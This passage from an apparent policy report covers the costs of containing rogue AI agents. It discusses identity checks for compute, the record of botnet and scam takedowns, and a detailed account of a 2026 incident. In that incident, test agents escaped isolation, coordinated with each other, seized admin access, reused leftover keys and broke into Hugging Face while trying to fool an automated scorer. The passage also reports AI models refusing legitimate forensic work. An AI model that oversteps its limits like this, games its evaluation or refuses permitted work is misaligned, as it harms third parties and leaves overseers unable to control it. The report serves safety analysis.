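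The rule's threshold is far above the computing power a rogue agent may need. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives it as 12 million units of total processing performance, equivalent to about 760 H100s rated at roughly 15,800 each. The largest model that copied itself in Palisade's experiment needed two H100s. The rule may make data centres more careful about their biggest customers, but neither it nor the January rule requires them to identify someone who rents one or two processors for a week.

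The argument for a general requirement starts with past abuse. *Commerce Dept. proposes rule establishing parameters to verify foreign customers* (Friedman, 2024) quotes the department's explanation that foreign attackers had used American cloud services for theft and espionage and to threaten critical infrastructure. Identity checks help investigators and keep out banned customers. They should also work well against agents that operate alone, since these agents have no identity documents of their own and would have to steal, borrow or fake them.

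The main privacy objection to identity checks is that collections of identity documents attract thieves. Geudens (2026), in *How KYC and AML laws fuel identity theft in the AI age*, cites the theft of personal data on about 1.2 million people from a company serving recycling centres in Flanders. That company wasn't checking the identities of cloud customers, so the theft is only an analogy. Such thefts would also make the checks less effective, because stolen documents make later checks easier to pass. A provider could delete the passport scan and keep only a record that the customer passed, but investigators would then have less information.

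Anthropic limits the problem by checking only some users. SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026) reports that, from 8 July, the company could ask people with flagged accounts for a passport or driving licence and a selfie. A spokesperson presented this as a way for users to appeal instead of losing their accounts outright. Users have criticised the data retention policies of Persona, which carries out the checks. Compute providers could likewise ask for documents only when a customer's behaviour looks suspicious. This would be cheaper and less intrusive than checking everyone, but an agent could do harm before the provider asked for documents.

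Cost is a weaker objection, though not a trivial one. Suppose providers check a million new customers a year at $3 each, and the checks drive away 20,000 honest customers who would have brought in $100 of profit each. The total cost, including lost profit, is $5 million. In the earlier model, the checks would have to prevent about 15 of the 100 weekly arrivals to pay for themselves. Checking only foreign customers would save less than it seems, because a provider can't tell who is foreign without asking every customer for some information, and a thief can claim to be American.

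Operators could also move to countries without such rules. The November rule was itself a response to moves of this kind. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau that issued it, said the rule was meant to stop companies from getting around chip restrictions through data centres in third countries. Small operators can move even more easily because they need so little computing power.

The checks are still useful when they displace agents to foreign hosts, because moving can raise an agent's costs. The self-funding agent described earlier earns $370 a week and pays $350 in rent. If it had to use a foreign host that charged 10% more, its rent would be $385 and it could no longer afford to run. An agent that earned $1,000 a week could easily pay the higher rent. Checks in several large markets would therefore be more useful than checks in one, but they don't have to cover the whole world to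 reduce the number of agents that can cover their own costs.

### Agents that need no account

An agent that runs an open-weight model on a hijacked machine escapes most of these measures, because it has no accounts to close and pays no bills. A cloud company's identity checks don't stop an agent that has broken into a verified customer's server. The host can disconnect that server, but that also cuts off the customer's business, so it may hesitate where it would have closed a criminal's account immediately.

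If the machine is in an office or a home, there is no hosting company to shut it down. Defenders have to persuade the owner to clean it, and they have to reach the owner through an internet provider that may know only which household pays for the connection. An agent on its operator's own computer is even harder to remove, because the owner doesn't want it removed. Police would need to identify the operator and get a warrant, and the operator may live in a country that will not cooperate.

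A court can still cut an agent off from its operator by transferring the domain it takes instructions through to someone else. An agent that commits fraud has to receive the money somewhere, and a bank can freeze the account that collects it. Neither method works against an agent that copies itself, uses no fixed domain and steals computing power instead of money. Defenders then have to find and clean each machine it runs on and fix the weakness that let it in, or another copy can take over the same machine.

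## How long botnet and scam takedowns last

Figures on how long AI agents stay down after a takedown are hard to find because companies have only recently begun removing them. For about 20 years, researchers have measured takedowns of older targets such as phishing sites, websites that sell cyberattacks, and botnets (networks of hijacked computers under common control). Most of these takedowns reduced harm for a few weeks at best. A few had lasting effects, for reasons that apply only partly to AI agents.

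### Phishing sites

A phishing site imitates a bank or shop to collect visitors' passwords. For *Examining the Impact of Website Take-down on Phishing*, Moore and Clayton (2007) checked reported sites twice an hour in spring 2007 to see when each one disappeared. The 1,695 ordinary sites in their sample lasted 62 hours on average, but half were gone within 20 hours. A few long-lived sites raised the average, including one that lasted more than 17 weeks.

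They used visitor records that some sites had left exposed to estimate that a site collected details from 18 people if it disappeared within a day, and from about 8 more for each extra day it stayed up. An average site therefore caught about 30 people. These rough figures imply that removing every site within a day would have spared only about 40% of the victims.

About half of the reports concerned a single gang, rock-phish, which had made takedowns less effective. People reached its fake bank sites through a pool of hijacked machines, so when an internet provider disconnected one machine, the web address led to another. The gang added machines nearly as fast as it lost them, and its domains lasted 95 hours on average. When it began rotating through hundreds of machines a week, the average rose to 196 hours.

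Defenders could have done better by removing the domains and the machines together. But the number of domains removed on a given day was almost unrelated to the number of machines removed, which suggests that domain companies and internet providers were hardly cooperating. The firms that banks hired to remove sites didn't cooperate much either. CircleID (2008) reported a later finding by the same researchers that a site lasted about five days longer when the firm hired to remove it didn't know about it. Sharing lists of known sites would have been an easy improvement, and sharing lists of rogue agents' accounts and servers probably would be too.

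### Websites that sell attacks

A denial-of-service attack floods a website or an internet connection with traffic until it stops working. Websites called booters sell such attacks for as little as a few dollars a month, often to people who want to knock an opponent out of an online game. Police have repeatedly acted against booters, and researchers can count attacks before and after each action, so these cases are probably the best evidence on what repeated suppression achieves.

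Collier, Thomas and colleagues (2019), in *Booting the Booters*, used decoy servers that recorded attacks when booters tried to bounce traffic off them. They modelled the weekly number of attacks from June 2016 to April 2019, adjusting for season and a rising trend, and found five periods in which attacks fell well below the expected level, each coinciding with police action, a court case or the closure of a market. Vu, Kristoff and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Aftermath*, studied two larger waves of seizures, using four sets of attack data and the traffic to the seized sites.

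The last column of the table shows the fall in attacks multiplied by its duration. For example, a 30% fall for ten weeks prevents as many attacks as would normally happen in three weeks.

| Event | Fall in attacks | Duration | Weeks' worth of attacks prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| The forum HackForums closes its booter market, October 2016 | 30% | 13 weeks | 3.9 |
| A British court sentences a man over the booter vDOS, December 2017 | 24% | 3 weeks | 0.7 |
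| Police seize Webstresser, then the largest booter, April 2018 | 21% | 3 weeks | 0.6 |
| A US court sentences an author of the Mirai botnet, October 2018 | 40% | 8 weeks | 3.2 |
| The FBI seizes 15 domains and announces three arrests, December 2018 | 32% | 10 weeks | 3.2 |
| Police seize 49 domains, December 2022 | 20–40% | At most about 6 weeks | At most 2.4 |
| Police seize 13 more domains, May 2023 | No clear fall | None | About 0 |

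If the FBI repeated its 2018 operation every year with the same success, it would prevent about 6% of attacks. That might still be worth the money, but it would fall far short of containing them.

Even these figures may overstate the effects. Collier and colleagues identified the dips first, then looked for events that could explain them, and they warn that other causes are possible. The Mirai sentencing overlapped with other disruptions, and they found no consistent effect from court cases. Attacks also often fall around Christmas, which makes the two December operations hard to judge. *DDoS Hide & Seek* (2019) examined the 2018 operation using traffic data from a large internet exchange and two internet providers, and also found only a temporary reduction. One booter was soon running again under a new domain.

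The HackForums closure had the longest-lasting effect. It removed the place where customers found and compared booters, although it did not shut down any of the booters themselves. The seizure of Webstresser removed the biggest seller, but customers could still go to its competitors.

In the first of the two later waves, in December 2022, police seized the domains of 48 booters, about half of those then running. Of these, 25 came back, half of them within 19 hours. In the second, in May 2023, police seized 11 booters, nine of them for the second time, and all 11 returned. Those nine had also become faster, typically getting a site running about an hour after registering a new domain. The December wave seems to have driven out the less committed operators, so those hit in May were more determined and had more practice.

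The booters that returned after the first wave had 80–90% fewer visitors than before, but the number of attacks recovered within about six weeks. This happened because new booters opened and the two largest existing ones, which accounted for more than half of the attacks that booters reported, survived both waves. Web traffic therefore overstated the operation's success, and counts of closed sites or closed AI accounts could do the same.

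A much cheaper measure did comparatively well. From December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency bought Google adverts warning people who searched for booters that booter attacks are illegal. Attacks on British targets stopped growing, while attacks on American targets continued to climb. According to Vu and colleagues, the adverts cost only a few thousand pounds. Growth resumed after the campaign ended, so somebody had to keep paying for the adverts, and similar adverts elsewhere in Europe had mixed results. The campaign also relied on discouraging teenagers who had wrongly thought the attacks were legal, and professional criminals are unlikely to be put off so easily.

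### Cleaning infected machines

Shutting down a botnet's servers leaves the malware on its victims' computers, where it can stay for a long time. One example is the Conficker worm, which began spreading through Windows computers in November 2008. Each infected machine tried to contact 250 new domains a day for instructions. A group of companies and researchers registered or blocked those domains before the operators could use them, so the machines contacted the group's servers instead, a technique known as sinkholing. In March 2009, the group's mistakes twice let the operators back into part of the network, which they used to sell fake antivirus software and later abandoned.

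*Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) used the Conficker sinkhole's records to track infections in 62 countries until September 2014. Nearly a million machines were still infected six years after the takedown began. In the median country, the number of infected machines fell by 37% a year after its peak. In many countries, Conficker disappeared more slowly than the old versions of Windows it ran on.

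Some countries had set up national centres to help people clean their computers, but Conficker infections fell no faster there, possibly because internet providers didn't bother customers about a botnet nobody was using. If so, that was probably a mistake, because an infected machine is often open to other attackers. About 15% of the internet addresses infected with GameOver Zeus, a more recent and dangerous botnet, also appeared in records of Conficker infections.

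Clean-up can go much faster if the provider cuts off most of an infected customer's internet access. *Cleaning Up the Internet of Evil Things* (Çetin, Gañán and colleagues, 2019) describes a randomised trial with a European internet provider. The customers in the trial had devices infected with Mirai, malware that spreads mainly through cameras, routers and similar equipment. The provider quarantined 40 customers, who could reach only 41 approved websites and saw instructions for removing the malware. It emailed another 40 and did not notify a third group of 43 for two weeks.

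| Treatment | Clean after 14 days | Median time infected |
|---|---|---|
| Quarantine | 92% | 26 hours |
| Email only | 77% | 74 hours |
| No notice | 74% | 66 hours |

The emails had no measurable effect. Quarantine did, but the size of the effect is uncertain because each group had only about 40 customers. The clean-up rate was high even without any notice, partly because restarting a device removes Mirai. The device remains vulnerable, and in laboratory tests Mirai reinfected real devices within minutes. Yet when the researchers followed 97 customers from an earlier group for five months, only 5% became infected again. They couldn't fully explain the difference.

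Quarantine had also worked fairly well against a wider range of malware. *Let Me Out!* (Çetin, Altena and colleagues, 2018) covers 1,736 quarantines that the same provider imposed on 1,208 customers over about six months. Customers could release themselves the first two times, and about two-thirds did. Of these, 71% were clean after the first quarantine, and 48% of those quarantined again were clean after the second. Some customers were angry, especially those running a business from home, and some threatened to leave. Few providers quarantine customers, perhaps because they take on the costs and complaints while the benefits go largely to strangers.

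### Networks that came back

The best-known botnet takedowns have had very different outcomes.

| Network | Takedown | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Rustock, which sent spam | March 2011 | It did not return |
| TrickBot, which gave criminals access to computers | October 2020 | It was active again within weeks, and its operators retired it in early 2022 |
| Emotet, which installed other criminals' malware | January 2021 | It returned after ten months |
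| Lumma Stealer, which stole passwords | May 2025 | It was close to its earlier level within about two months |
| DanaBot, which stole banking details | May 2025 | It returned after about six months |

Emotet's return is the most discouraging because the takedown was thorough. Police in eight countries cooperated to seize its servers, Ukrainian police arrested two suspected members, and police later used the network to send infected computers an update that removed the malware. But Emotet's operators still had partners who could help them rebuild. TrickBot had survived its own takedown three months before Emotet's, and in November 2021 computers infected with TrickBot began installing a new version of Emotet.

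Rustock is a counterexample because nobody had arrested its operators. Microsoft and US marshals removed its servers from hosting companies in seven American cities at once, and Microsoft also blocked the domains that the infected computers would have contacted next. The operators could no longer reach the computers they had hijacked. TrickBot's operators could still reach their infected computers because Microsoft and its partners disabled only 120 of the 128 servers they had identified, and a few surviving servers can be enough to direct infected computers to new servers.

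The takedowns of 2026 are too recent to judge properly, but one already looks incomplete. In June, a police campaign called Operation Endgame hit three criminal services, SocGholish, Amadey and StealC (Fadilpašić, 2026, *'27 million stolen login credentials have been recovered'*). Police took hundreds of servers offline and froze €41 million in cryptocurrency (Baba Aissa, 2026, *Opération Endgame*). Less than five months later, StealC was a target again, alongside Gootloader and CastleRAT, in an operation announced on 12 November (Otto, 2026, *International operation dismantles malware networks, exposes 6.4 million stolen credentials*). StealC may have recovered, or the first operation may have missed some of it.

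In the November operation, police seized 235 servers, as Zorz reported in *Operation Endgame malware takedown turns up over 6 million stolen logins* (2026). They also seized 218 domains and cleaned 681 websites, according to the Dutch police in *Internationale actie maakt netwerken van cybercriminelen onschadelijk* (2026). Gootloader spread through hacked websites that appeared high in search results, so cleaning those websites took away its route to new victims. The effect should therefore last longer than if police had only seized servers, unless the website owners leave open the weaknesses that let Gootloader in.

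Actions against scammers have produced large totals but little evidence of how long their effects last. WhatsApp closed 6.8 million accounts linked to scam centres in the first half of 2025, or about 260,000 a week, which suggests that scammers could replace them cheaply. In October 2025, Myanmar's army raided KK Park, a compound where people carried out online scams, many of them against their will, and more than 1,500 people fled to Thailand. A raid like this can free people, but it can also send the managers to another compound. Studies that measured scam losses before and after such an action are hard to find, though researchers have made this kind of comparison for booters.

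### What makes a takedown last

Arrests help, but they don't fully explain which takedowns last. Rustock stayed down although nobody was arrested, and Emotet returned after two arrests. The United States charged 16 people over DanaBot, but most were out of its reach. Collier and colleagues consider it an open question whether a takedown needs arrests to work, although an operator in custody can't reopen the next day. Arrests can also frighten people who are still free. After the seizures of December 2022, one booter operator wrote that the income was risky and unsustainable, and another offered the source code for sale.

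Cutting off a payment method can do lasting damage even when criminals find a substitute. After PayPal closed accounts linked to booters, vDOS switched to Bitcoin, but only 11% of the customers who had paid through PayPal followed, according to research that Collier and colleagues cite. vDOS probably remained profitable until the police arrested its operators. Seizing savings should also help, since an operator with no money can't easily rent new servers. In what is probably the largest such case, the US seized about $15 billion in bitcoin in October 2025 from Chen Zhi, the chairman of a Cambodian conglomerate accused of running scam compounds. Cambodia arrested Chen in January 2026 and sent him to China, so the case may eventually provide better evidence on what seizures and arrests achieve together.

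Reputation matters to criminals who sell to other criminals. The National Crime Agency set up fake booters and later revealed this, partly to make customers distrust real ones. Lumma Stealer survived the loss of about 2,300 domains, but its activity fell for a time in autumn 2025 after somebody published personal details of its alleged members. Many customers moved to rivals, including StealC, so the exposure may not have reduced the number of stolen passwords.

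Repairing the infected machines is the only one of these measures that also protects victims from other criminals. It is slow unless someone has a strong reason to do it, and it does not help much if the operators can easily find new machines, as the rock-phish gang could.

Takedowns lasted when the operators lost something they couldn't quickly replace, whether contact with their machines, a supply of customers or their own freedom. Losing only domains and servers rarely stopped them for long, because these are cheap and criminals often had spares.

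### How far the comparison with AI agents holds

Botnet and scam takedowns are a fairly good comparison for agents run by criminals. A person chooses the targets and collects the money, and that person can go to prison, lose savings or decide that the risk is too high. The comparison is weaker for an agent acting alone. Nearly half of the booter operators in the first wave quit, but fear or embarrassment presumably would not make such an agent quit. An agent that steals instead of selling a service also has no customers to lose.

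Botnets also depend on instructions from a few people. When defenders took over Conficker's domains, the infected computers kept checking for instructions, but the operators could no longer use them. An agent that carries its own model and its own goal, as the copies in Palisade's chain did, could continue without instructions. Defenders would then have to remove every copy, so Conficker's slow clean-up is a more relevant precedent than its successful takedown. An agent that rents a hosted model is closer to an ordinary botnet, since it depends on the company that hosts the model.

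Investigators can disrupt a botnet even if it has no central server. The Brussels Times' *Years-long Europol-backed effort dismantles global botnet controlling 1m devices* (2026) describes the takedown on 31 August of Sality, a botnet whose infected machines, as many as a million at the peak, passed messages directly to one another. Investigators redirected the machines' traffic. This method relied on the machines having to communicate with each other, so it would not work against rogue agents that did not need to coordinate.

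Rogue agents' need for computing power helps defenders. Mirai can run unnoticed on a cheap camera, but an agent that hijacked two H100s would cost their owner $840 to $1,344 a week in lost capacity, at the rental prices given earlier. A company losing that much would probably investigate, whereas most Conficker victims had little reason to look for the worm. Spreading a model over household devices hides the loss but also reduces the number of agents. At 15 television boxes per agent, as in Zhou and Freeman's test, a million hijacked boxes would support only about 67,000 slow agents. The defenders' advantage will shrink as small models improve.

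Agents may also be better than botnets at getting back into computers. Conficker used a few fixed methods to spread, so installing an update and choosing strong passwords protected a computer. The worm that Guan and colleagues tested kept retrying machines that had resisted it. The 5% reinfection rate for customers whose devices had Mirai may therefore be too low for agents, particularly if the owner fixes only the weakness that the first copy used.

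Converting the measured clean-up speeds into removal rates makes them comparable with the earlier model. The conversion is approximate because real removals slow down as the easy cases disappear, and because Conficker's figure includes some new infections.

| What defenders removed | Measurement | Removal rate per week |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary phishing sites | Average life of 62 hours | 2.7 |
| Mirai, with quarantine | 92% clean after 14 days | 1.3 |
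| Mirai, with no notice | 74% clean after 14 days | 0.7 |
| Conficker | 37% fewer a year | 0.009 |

In the earlier examples, an agent that barely covers its rent copies itself at a rate of 0.1 per week, and one that steals its computing power does so at 1.85 per week. Every rate in the table except Conficker's would be enough to contain the first agent, but only the rate for phishing sites would contain the second. Even if internet providers quarantined infected customers as effectively as in the Mirai trial, a population of agents that steal computing power would double about every eight days.

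The phishing figure shows that removal can be fast enough, at least for an easy target. Phishing sites are easy targets because they have to be public to attract victims, and the banks they imitate have the money and motive to track them down. An agent on a stranger's server can stay hidden, and there may be no company with a comparable reason to pay for its removal.

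## What one incident cost: the Hugging Face intrusion

The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026 is the best-documented case of rogue agents so far. The company that lost control of the agents, the company they broke into and an outside investigator have published accounts. These show fairly clearly what the clean-up involved and who did it, but they include very little about how much it cost.

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which a model has to exploit flaws in real software. According to its technical report on the incident, OpenAI ran the test without the safeguards it puts on its public products because it wanted to measure the models' full capabilities. Most of the activity came from a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest from GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had meant to keep both models from reaching the internet.

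### Six weeks of warning signs

| Date in 2026 | Event | Recorded by |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | An OpenAI team notices agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission | OpenAI |
| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to an ExploitGym run, which they allow to continue | OpenAI |
| 5 July | Staff find that agents have taken administrator control of an internal service, and shut it down | OpenAI |
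| 7 July | Hacking tests resume | OpenAI |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again | OpenAI |
| 11 July | Agents enter Hugging Face's production systems | Both |
| 13 July | Hugging Face cuts off their access | Hugging Face; OpenAI's record of the intrusion ends the same day |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the attack without knowing who was behind it | Both |
| 19 July | A security alert leads OpenAI to investigate a test run | OpenAI |
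| 20 July | OpenAI recognises the intruders as its own agents | OpenAI |

The whole campaign lasted about four and a half days, and the agents were inside Hugging Face's systems for about two and a half of them. The two companies' accounts agree on when the agents were inside. Some reports describe a four-day break-in because Hugging Face's reconstruction starts on 9 July, when the agents were still preparing the attack from a third party's server. Dubach notes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that Hugging Face later corrected its wording.

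That is quick compared with ordinary intrusions, which took a median of 14 days to detect in Mandiant's data. OpenAI did much worse. It had seen agents on the internet without permission 46 days before they entered Hugging Face, and it didn't realise they had entered until nine days afterwards. On 17 July, it contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. The connection emerged three days later, when OpenAI found stolen Hugging Face credentials during its own investigation and asked Hugging Face to help cancel them. OpenAI acknowledges that Hugging Face had already replaced two of them.

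The events of early July also resemble a failed takedown. OpenAI removed the compromised service, blocked the weaknesses it knew about and brought a rebuilt version online on 6 July. Less than two days later, agents got back onto the internet through a weakness OpenAI had not known about.

### Hundreds of agents and 17,600 actions

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in these tests, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but roughly 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined the attack. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended.

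Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 of the attackers' actions from the surviving records, so the true total is at least that high. The daily totals in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* show that 7,677 of these actions, or 44%, took place on Saturday 11 July. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that serious ones reach somebody within minutes on any day, which suggests that the weekend slowed its response.

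Forlini (2026) reported in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* that most of the actions failed. An agent loses very little when an action fails, but investigators still had to examine the failures. At the earlier rate of $10 for a ten-minute review, checking every action by hand would have cost about $176,000 and taken one analyst well over a year. Hugging Face used AI to do the analysis in hours. It concluded that "machine-speed offense makes ordinary weaknesses more expensive for defenders" (quoted in Willison, 2026).

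The lasting damage seems small for an attack of this size. The agents obtained administrator-level access and copied private source code, but the only customer content they opened was five datasets apparently related to the test, according to Hugging Face's timeline, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026). Hugging Face thought the agents wanted to steal the test answers. METR found that they could already produce valid answers and mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked in order to fool it. Either way, they had little interest in anyone else's data, so nearly all the known costs come from responding to the intrusion.

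### The bill

| Item | Who bore it | What is known |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency response | Hugging Face | Staff worked round the clock; no figure |
| Replacing credentials | Hugging Face and its users | No figure |
| Rebuilding infrastructure | Hugging Face | About a third of the total; no price |
| Forensic work | Hugging Face | Outside specialists and its own computing; no figure |
| Searching OpenAI's records | OpenAI | 3 million processor hours; outsiders estimate $4–15 million |
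| Independent investigation | OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research | Three people, six days on site, about $400,000 in computing credits |
| Cleaning OpenAI's own systems | OpenAI | No figure |
| Paused training | OpenAI | Two weeks; no figure |
| Withdrawn research model | OpenAI | No figure |
| Legal costs | OpenAI and the group suing it | No figure |
| Loss of reputation | OpenAI | No figure |
| Fixing and updating other software | JFrog and its customers | No figure |

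#### Hugging Face and its users

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) lists what the company did in the first few days. The company closed the weaknesses the agents had used, removed the agents from its systems, cancelled the stolen credentials and began replacing others as a precaution. It also brought in forensic specialists and reported the attack to law enforcement.

Part of the cost came from uncertainty about what the agents had done. Rob Lee, a co-author of an industry post-mortem, explains in an article for SANS, a security training organisation, that the agents left scattered pieces of test code. Responders could not tell these from rootkits, programs that hide an attacker's presence. Hugging Face therefore rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure from clean copies instead of working out which machines were safe. An attacker who leaves confusing evidence can force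 a rebuild like this without damaging anything, and the agents probably did so by accident.

Safeguards meant to prevent attacks also made this one harder to suppress. When Hugging Face asked Anthropic's models to help analyse the attack, they refused much of the work because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The team switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, which it ran on its own servers. Hugging Face says this is not an argument against safeguards, and a developer could perhaps solve much of the problem by approving trusted investigators in advance.

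The intrusion also took up users' time, though no report on the incident includes an estimate of how much. Hugging Face advised users to replace their access tokens and check their accounts for recent activity. If 100,000 users spent ten minutes each on this, and their time was worth $60 an hour, the cost would be $1 million.

The one large sum connected with Hugging Face is the $100 million worth of computing power that its chief executive, Clément Delangue, requested from OpenAI to help Hugging Face's community build cyber defences. The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it* calls the request an invoice, but it is not an estimate of Hugging Face's losses and does not show that the intrusion cost anything close to $100 million.

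#### OpenAI

OpenAI used AI models to search more than 7 billion log entries, which had taken 3 million hours of processor time by early August. In *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis*, Forlini (2026) reports that three infrastructure experts valued this time at between $4 million and $15 million, depending on the processors, and considers $7 million a safe bet. The range is plausible, because an H100 rents for $2.50–4 an hour at the prices given earlier, so 3 million hours on one would cost $7.5–12 million.

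OpenAI may have taken this computing from its existing research budget instead of buying more. It would still be a cost, because the processors could have done other work. The investigation continued after the estimate, so the final amount is probably higher.

The independent investigation was cheap by comparison. Two people from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, worked at OpenAI for a total of six days, or at most 18 working days between them. They took no payment but used about $400,000 in free credits for OpenAI's models. If those credits carried the 70% margin that OpenAI reportedly earns on computing, they cost the company about $120,000. The 18 days exclude work done elsewhere, including most of the writing of a 91-page report, so METR and Redwood presumably paid a good part of the cost.

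OpenAI also had to clean its own systems. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found keys that earlier agents had left behind and used them to regain administrator access. Responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created, disabled 311 software repositories and began rebuilding a whole cluster of machines. OpenAI later stopped all work on the research prototype and on models derived from it. OpenAI describes the prototype as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, so abandoning it may have cost far more than searching the logs.

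The pause in training could be another large cost. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) quotes the company as saying that it "incurred great cost" in making its security changes, but OpenAI has published no total. It also told reporters that the new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the Hugging Face intrusion. If OpenAI would have needed some of them anyway, attributing the full cost of the pause to the intrusion would overstate what the intrusion cost.

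The legal costs have only begun. On 29 September, a public-interest law group sued OpenAI (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). The suit asks the court to stop OpenAI's agents from hacking again, and OpenAI calls it meritless (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*). The group argues that OpenAI knew its agents were rogue before the intrusion (Law360, *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*). OpenAI's own report partly supports this claim. Staff knew in May that agents had reached the internet and in early July that agents had taken over an internal service, but there is no sign that anyone knew about the Hugging Face intrusion before 20 July.

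Damage to OpenAI's reputation is even harder to estimate. The company is preparing to sell shares to the public, and Forlini expects its handling of the incident to affect the share price. That loss could be larger than all the others combined. But if customers move to a competitor, that competitor gains much of what OpenAI loses, so the cost to society is smaller than the cost to OpenAI.

#### Everyone else

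The agents also used accounts on four other services, whose owners had to check what had happened. JFrog had to fix its software, which the agents had exploited inside OpenAI. Willison counts eight flaws fixed in a single update and credited to OpenAI staff. Finding them has some value, since criminals could have found them first, but every company that runs the software now has to install the update.

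Security staff at other organisations also spent time on the incident. According to the Cloud Security Alliance (2026), an industry body, nearly 700 security chiefs attended a meeting about it on 23 July, and more than 50 contributed to the resulting guidance. If each attendee spent one hour at $150 an hour, the meeting alone would have cost about $105,000, though some of that time would also be useful preparation for later attacks.

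#### What the figures add up to

Only the log search and the computing credits have a dollar value, and together they total between $4.4 million and $15.4 million. OpenAI bore nearly all of this cost. Hugging Face has published no costs, so these figures don't show whether OpenAI, the company responsible, paid for most of the clean-up.

The log search alone cost $7 million, or $10,000 for each of the 700 agents in the attack, ten times the $1,000 per removal in the earlier model. OpenAI would have had to search most of the same logs even if only seven agents had taken part, so the search is better treated as a large fixed cost per incident than as a cost per agent.

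### What acting earlier would have cost

OpenAI had at least three chances to prevent the intrusion with measures that look minor compared with these consequences. In May, the team that noticed the agents' messages and internet access could have warned more people. On 27 June, the staff on call could have stopped the test. After 5 July, the company could have kept its hacking tests paused until it understood what the agents had been doing. Instead, it resumed them two days later, when the leaders responsible for incident response still did not understand how significant the agents' messages were.

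OpenAI has not said what stopping a run would have cost. If the wasted computing and the delay came to $200,000, stopping would have been worthwhile if the chance of an incident like this one was above about 3%, or 1 in 35. That counts only the $7 million log search. Including Hugging Face's costs and the paused training would lower the threshold, perhaps by a lot. The decision was harder in June than it looks now, because security teams get many false alarms, and OpenAI hasn't published how many it gets.

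The case for waiting after 5 July is stronger. By then, OpenAI had found agents in control of an internal service. Within three weeks, it had disabled ExploitGym and shut down the prototype anyway, so waiting would mostly have brought the same delay forward.

Better monitoring could also have raised the alarm. OpenAI says that the monitoring system it had deployed by August, which reads models' written reasoning as well as their actions, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The system wasn't running on these tests in July because OpenAI had concentrated such monitoring on its staff's use of coding agents. Delangue told Forlini that watching agents' logs sounded like a basic part of monitoring them.

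OpenAI's claim is plausible, since the agents often wrote openly about what they were doing and recognised that the attack was outside their task. But OpenAI made the claim with hindsight and didn't say how many false alarms the system would have raised, and METR's investigation did not cover it. An alert would also have achieved nothing if staff had again let the test continue. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false, and this rule may matter as much as the monitor. Fortune reports that the new controls add an average of 20% to the computing needed for some parts of training.

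Two other measures might have had few drawbacks. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that giving models the instructions and surrounding software from its public products cut their tendency to attack systems outside the task by more than 99%. The instructions tell an agent to stay within bounds. This should not greatly distort a test of whether the agent can exploit the intended target, although OpenAI would have to check.

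The company could also have changed the tasks. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, 198 of which no model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages. Removing them would have taken away much of the motive to cheat, but it would also have made the test less useful, since the test should reveal when a model can solve a task that none has solved before. It might be better to let agents report that a task is impossible and give them some credit when they are right.

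### Other laboratories' incidents in 2026

The other known cases were smaller, or at least there is less public evidence about them. Anthropic found the first three of its four incidents only after the Hugging Face attack prompted it to look, and Meta has disclosed a similar case. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group, attributes the Anthropic and Meta incidents to test environments that people had accidentally left open, and calls OpenAI's incident arguably the most serious.

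Anthropic and Meta could probably have prevented their incidents at very little cost, because checking whether a test has an internet connection is quick. OpenAI, however, had tried to block internet access, and its agents got through by finding flaws that nobody knew about. Preventing that requires several independent barriers, or a monitor that detects when one fails.

The AI Security Institute noticed its test agent's unusual network traffic without needing a victim to complain. Useful cost figures are hard to find for that case, the Gemini intrusions or any of the others. Even when an agent does no damage, each company whose systems it entered has to find out what it touched, so several small intrusions could together cost as much as one large one.

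### Agents that somebody could switch off

The models ran on OpenAI's own machines, so the company could end the episode once it found out. Its alert came just after noon UTC on 19 July, and responders began stopping the tests about five and a half hours later. By the next day they had blocked new runs. Nobody could shut down a criminal's agents this way if they were running an open-weight model on hijacked servers.

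Hugging Face got the agents out without OpenAI's help, but it may have been lucky. METR found that many of the agents' runs ended early on 12 July, for reasons it could not determine, and the number of recorded actions fell by half that day. The number of active agents was therefore already falling when Hugging Face cut them off. An attacker who kept launching new agents might have kept access for longer or come back through another weakness, as these agents had done inside OpenAI a few days earlier.

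The agents were also fairly careful with other people's property. A Hugging Face employee told Forlini that every time the agents issued a destructive command to the company's cloud systems, they used a setting that only simulates the result. A criminal might have deleted the data or demanded a ransom, and the harm, which cost little here, could then have cost more than the response.

Hugging Face was better prepared than most victims would be. It hosts AI models, had the processors to run one privately, and knew which one to choose. A hospital or a town council would probably have needed longer and paid outsiders for much of the work. But this was the first large case of its kind, and some of the money went on learning how to investigate such an incident, so OpenAI and Hugging Face should both be able to respond more cheaply next time.

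The incident gives a rough idea of what one intrusion can cost, but not of how many to expect. If it cost $20 million in total, five such incidents a year would cost $100 million and fifty would cost $1 billion. The disclosures of 2026 don't show which is closer to the actual number, since other developers may not have searched their records as thoroughly as Anthropic did.

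## What prevention costs and how much it stops

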